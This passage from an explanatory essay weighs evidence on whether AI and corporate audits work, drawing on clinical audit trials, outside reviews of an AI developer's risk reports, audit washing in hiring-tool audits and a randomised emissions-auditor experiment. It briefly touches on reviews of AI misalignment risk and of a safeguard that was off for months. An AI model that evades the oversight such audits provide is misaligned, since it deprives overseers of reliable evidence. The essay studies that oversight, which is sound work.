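The main difficulties were familiar management problems rather than technical ones. The company had to agree on common standards across units that worked independently, decide what the audit covered, persuade staff to change how they worked and measure actual outcomes. Measuring outcomes matters most here, because without it a company can't tell whether its audit helped. The study is good evidence of what makes such audits hard to carry out, but it was not designed to measure whether patients or employees were better off. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) is not an independent check on the earlier study, because three of its five authors are AstraZeneca employees.

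Medicine has much better evidence. In a clinical audit, someone measures how often doctors follow recommended practice and tells them the result. Noah Ivers and colleagues reviewed 140 randomised trials of such audits in 2012 and found that they typically raised compliance by about four percentage points, though a quarter of the results showed gains of 16 points or more. Feedback tended to work better when performance had been poor, when it was given more than once, and when it included clear targets and a plan. If the same applies to AI products, the bank should expect modest improvements on average, and more from repeated testing than from a single report.

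Research on internal audit in general is less conclusive. Matthew Ege found in 2015 that American companies with better internal audit functions had less misconduct by managers. But honest managers may be more willing to pay for good auditors, so the study can't show that the auditors reduced the misconduct.

### What organisations report and what auditors measure

Surveys are weak evidence of whether organisations test their AI controls. In their 2026 survey, for example, thirteen European institutes of internal auditors didn't ask what the auditors had tested, and nobody checked the answers. The institutes also represent auditors, who benefit if companies order more audits.

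Direct checks can show large gaps between what is required and what happens in practice, as the public audits of Australia's tax office and New York City's hiring law did. But they can't show how common such gaps are in general, because public auditors tend to choose cases where they expect problems.

A better survey would ask when respondents last tested a control, how many cases they tested and how many failed. The researchers could then ask a random sample of respondents for their records. Comparing the answers with the records would show how far claimed readiness exceeds actual readiness.

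### Outsiders checking Anthropic's own assurance

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a rare public example of outsiders comparing a company's account of its own risks with confidential evidence. Anthropic's risk reports cover, among other things, the risk that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR (2026) found that part of the February report inadequate because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, because other evidence had since appeared. Auditors need to check whether the evidence supports a conclusion even when they agree with the conclusion.

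In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Doubling the pace of progress is a warning threshold in its safety policy. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. In the same version, the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

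In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold and that the August report had understated the acceleration. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, which is less than two, but it left out the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold.

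METR had unusually good access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the audit and held about 15 interviews, and METR took no payment. The staff estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but said 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them.

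Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but it would justify hiding reassuring evidence as well as alarming evidence. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for the company's safety policy, said that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

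The value of a review depends partly on its terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of another part of the August report, though it made no redactions. In the November work, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, which at least lets readers see where the gaps are.

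On November 9 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. METR's review may have prompted the change, but an earlier version of the filing had already said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

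Companies can also report bad news about themselves. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic's August document disclosed an 11-month gap in a safeguard and downgraded a verdict from February. Anthropic was candid about one failure but too reassuring about another subject, so an outside check was still useful.

### Do audits legitimise products?

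Critics argue that an audit can do harm even if every statement in it is true. A company can choose an easy test, pass it and use the result to reassure people about things nobody examined. Staff learn to produce the documents auditors ask for, which takes time away from fixing problems. An audit can also make a product look acceptable when the real question is whether it should be sold at all. Some researchers call this "audit washing".

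Evidence from New York's audits supports the critics. Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor said its audit ensured its features were free of "any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted basic figures. One auditor used only test data and marked every result green on a dashboard. Another gave tools a "pass" even though demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

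More experienced audit firms may not solve the problem. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) warn that traditional firms could reduce ambitious methods to standard procedures and spread the work across subcontractors with tight deadlines. This is a prediction based on an early reading of laws and industry documents, rather than a measured result.

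Bad audits are a reason to change how audits work. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested such changes in the Indian state of Gujarat, among 473 industrial plants that had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less.

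This experiment supports both sides. Under the usual system, auditors falsely certified polluting plants, as the critics would expect, while the reformed audits reduced pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so nobody can be sure which mattered most. The results may also apply less well to internal audits of AI products, because pollution is easier to measure than whether a customer was treated fairly, and the auditors were outsiders.

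The evidence so far supports the critics on audits with a narrow criterion, weak data and nobody checking the auditors. It favors the defenders where auditors test the product itself and someone can verify their results. An internal audit could be of either kind. The bank's customers would have good reason to distrust an audit that only confirmed that a review policy exists, but one that planted 40 wrong refusals and counted how many the reviewers missed would be hard to pass with paperwork alone.

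The Gujarat experiment also suggests that rechecking a random sample of audits is a cheap safeguard. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, partly because auditors depend on data from the companies they audit. The bank's board could similarly have outside specialists repeat a random tenth of its auditors' tests, chosen after the auditors have finished.
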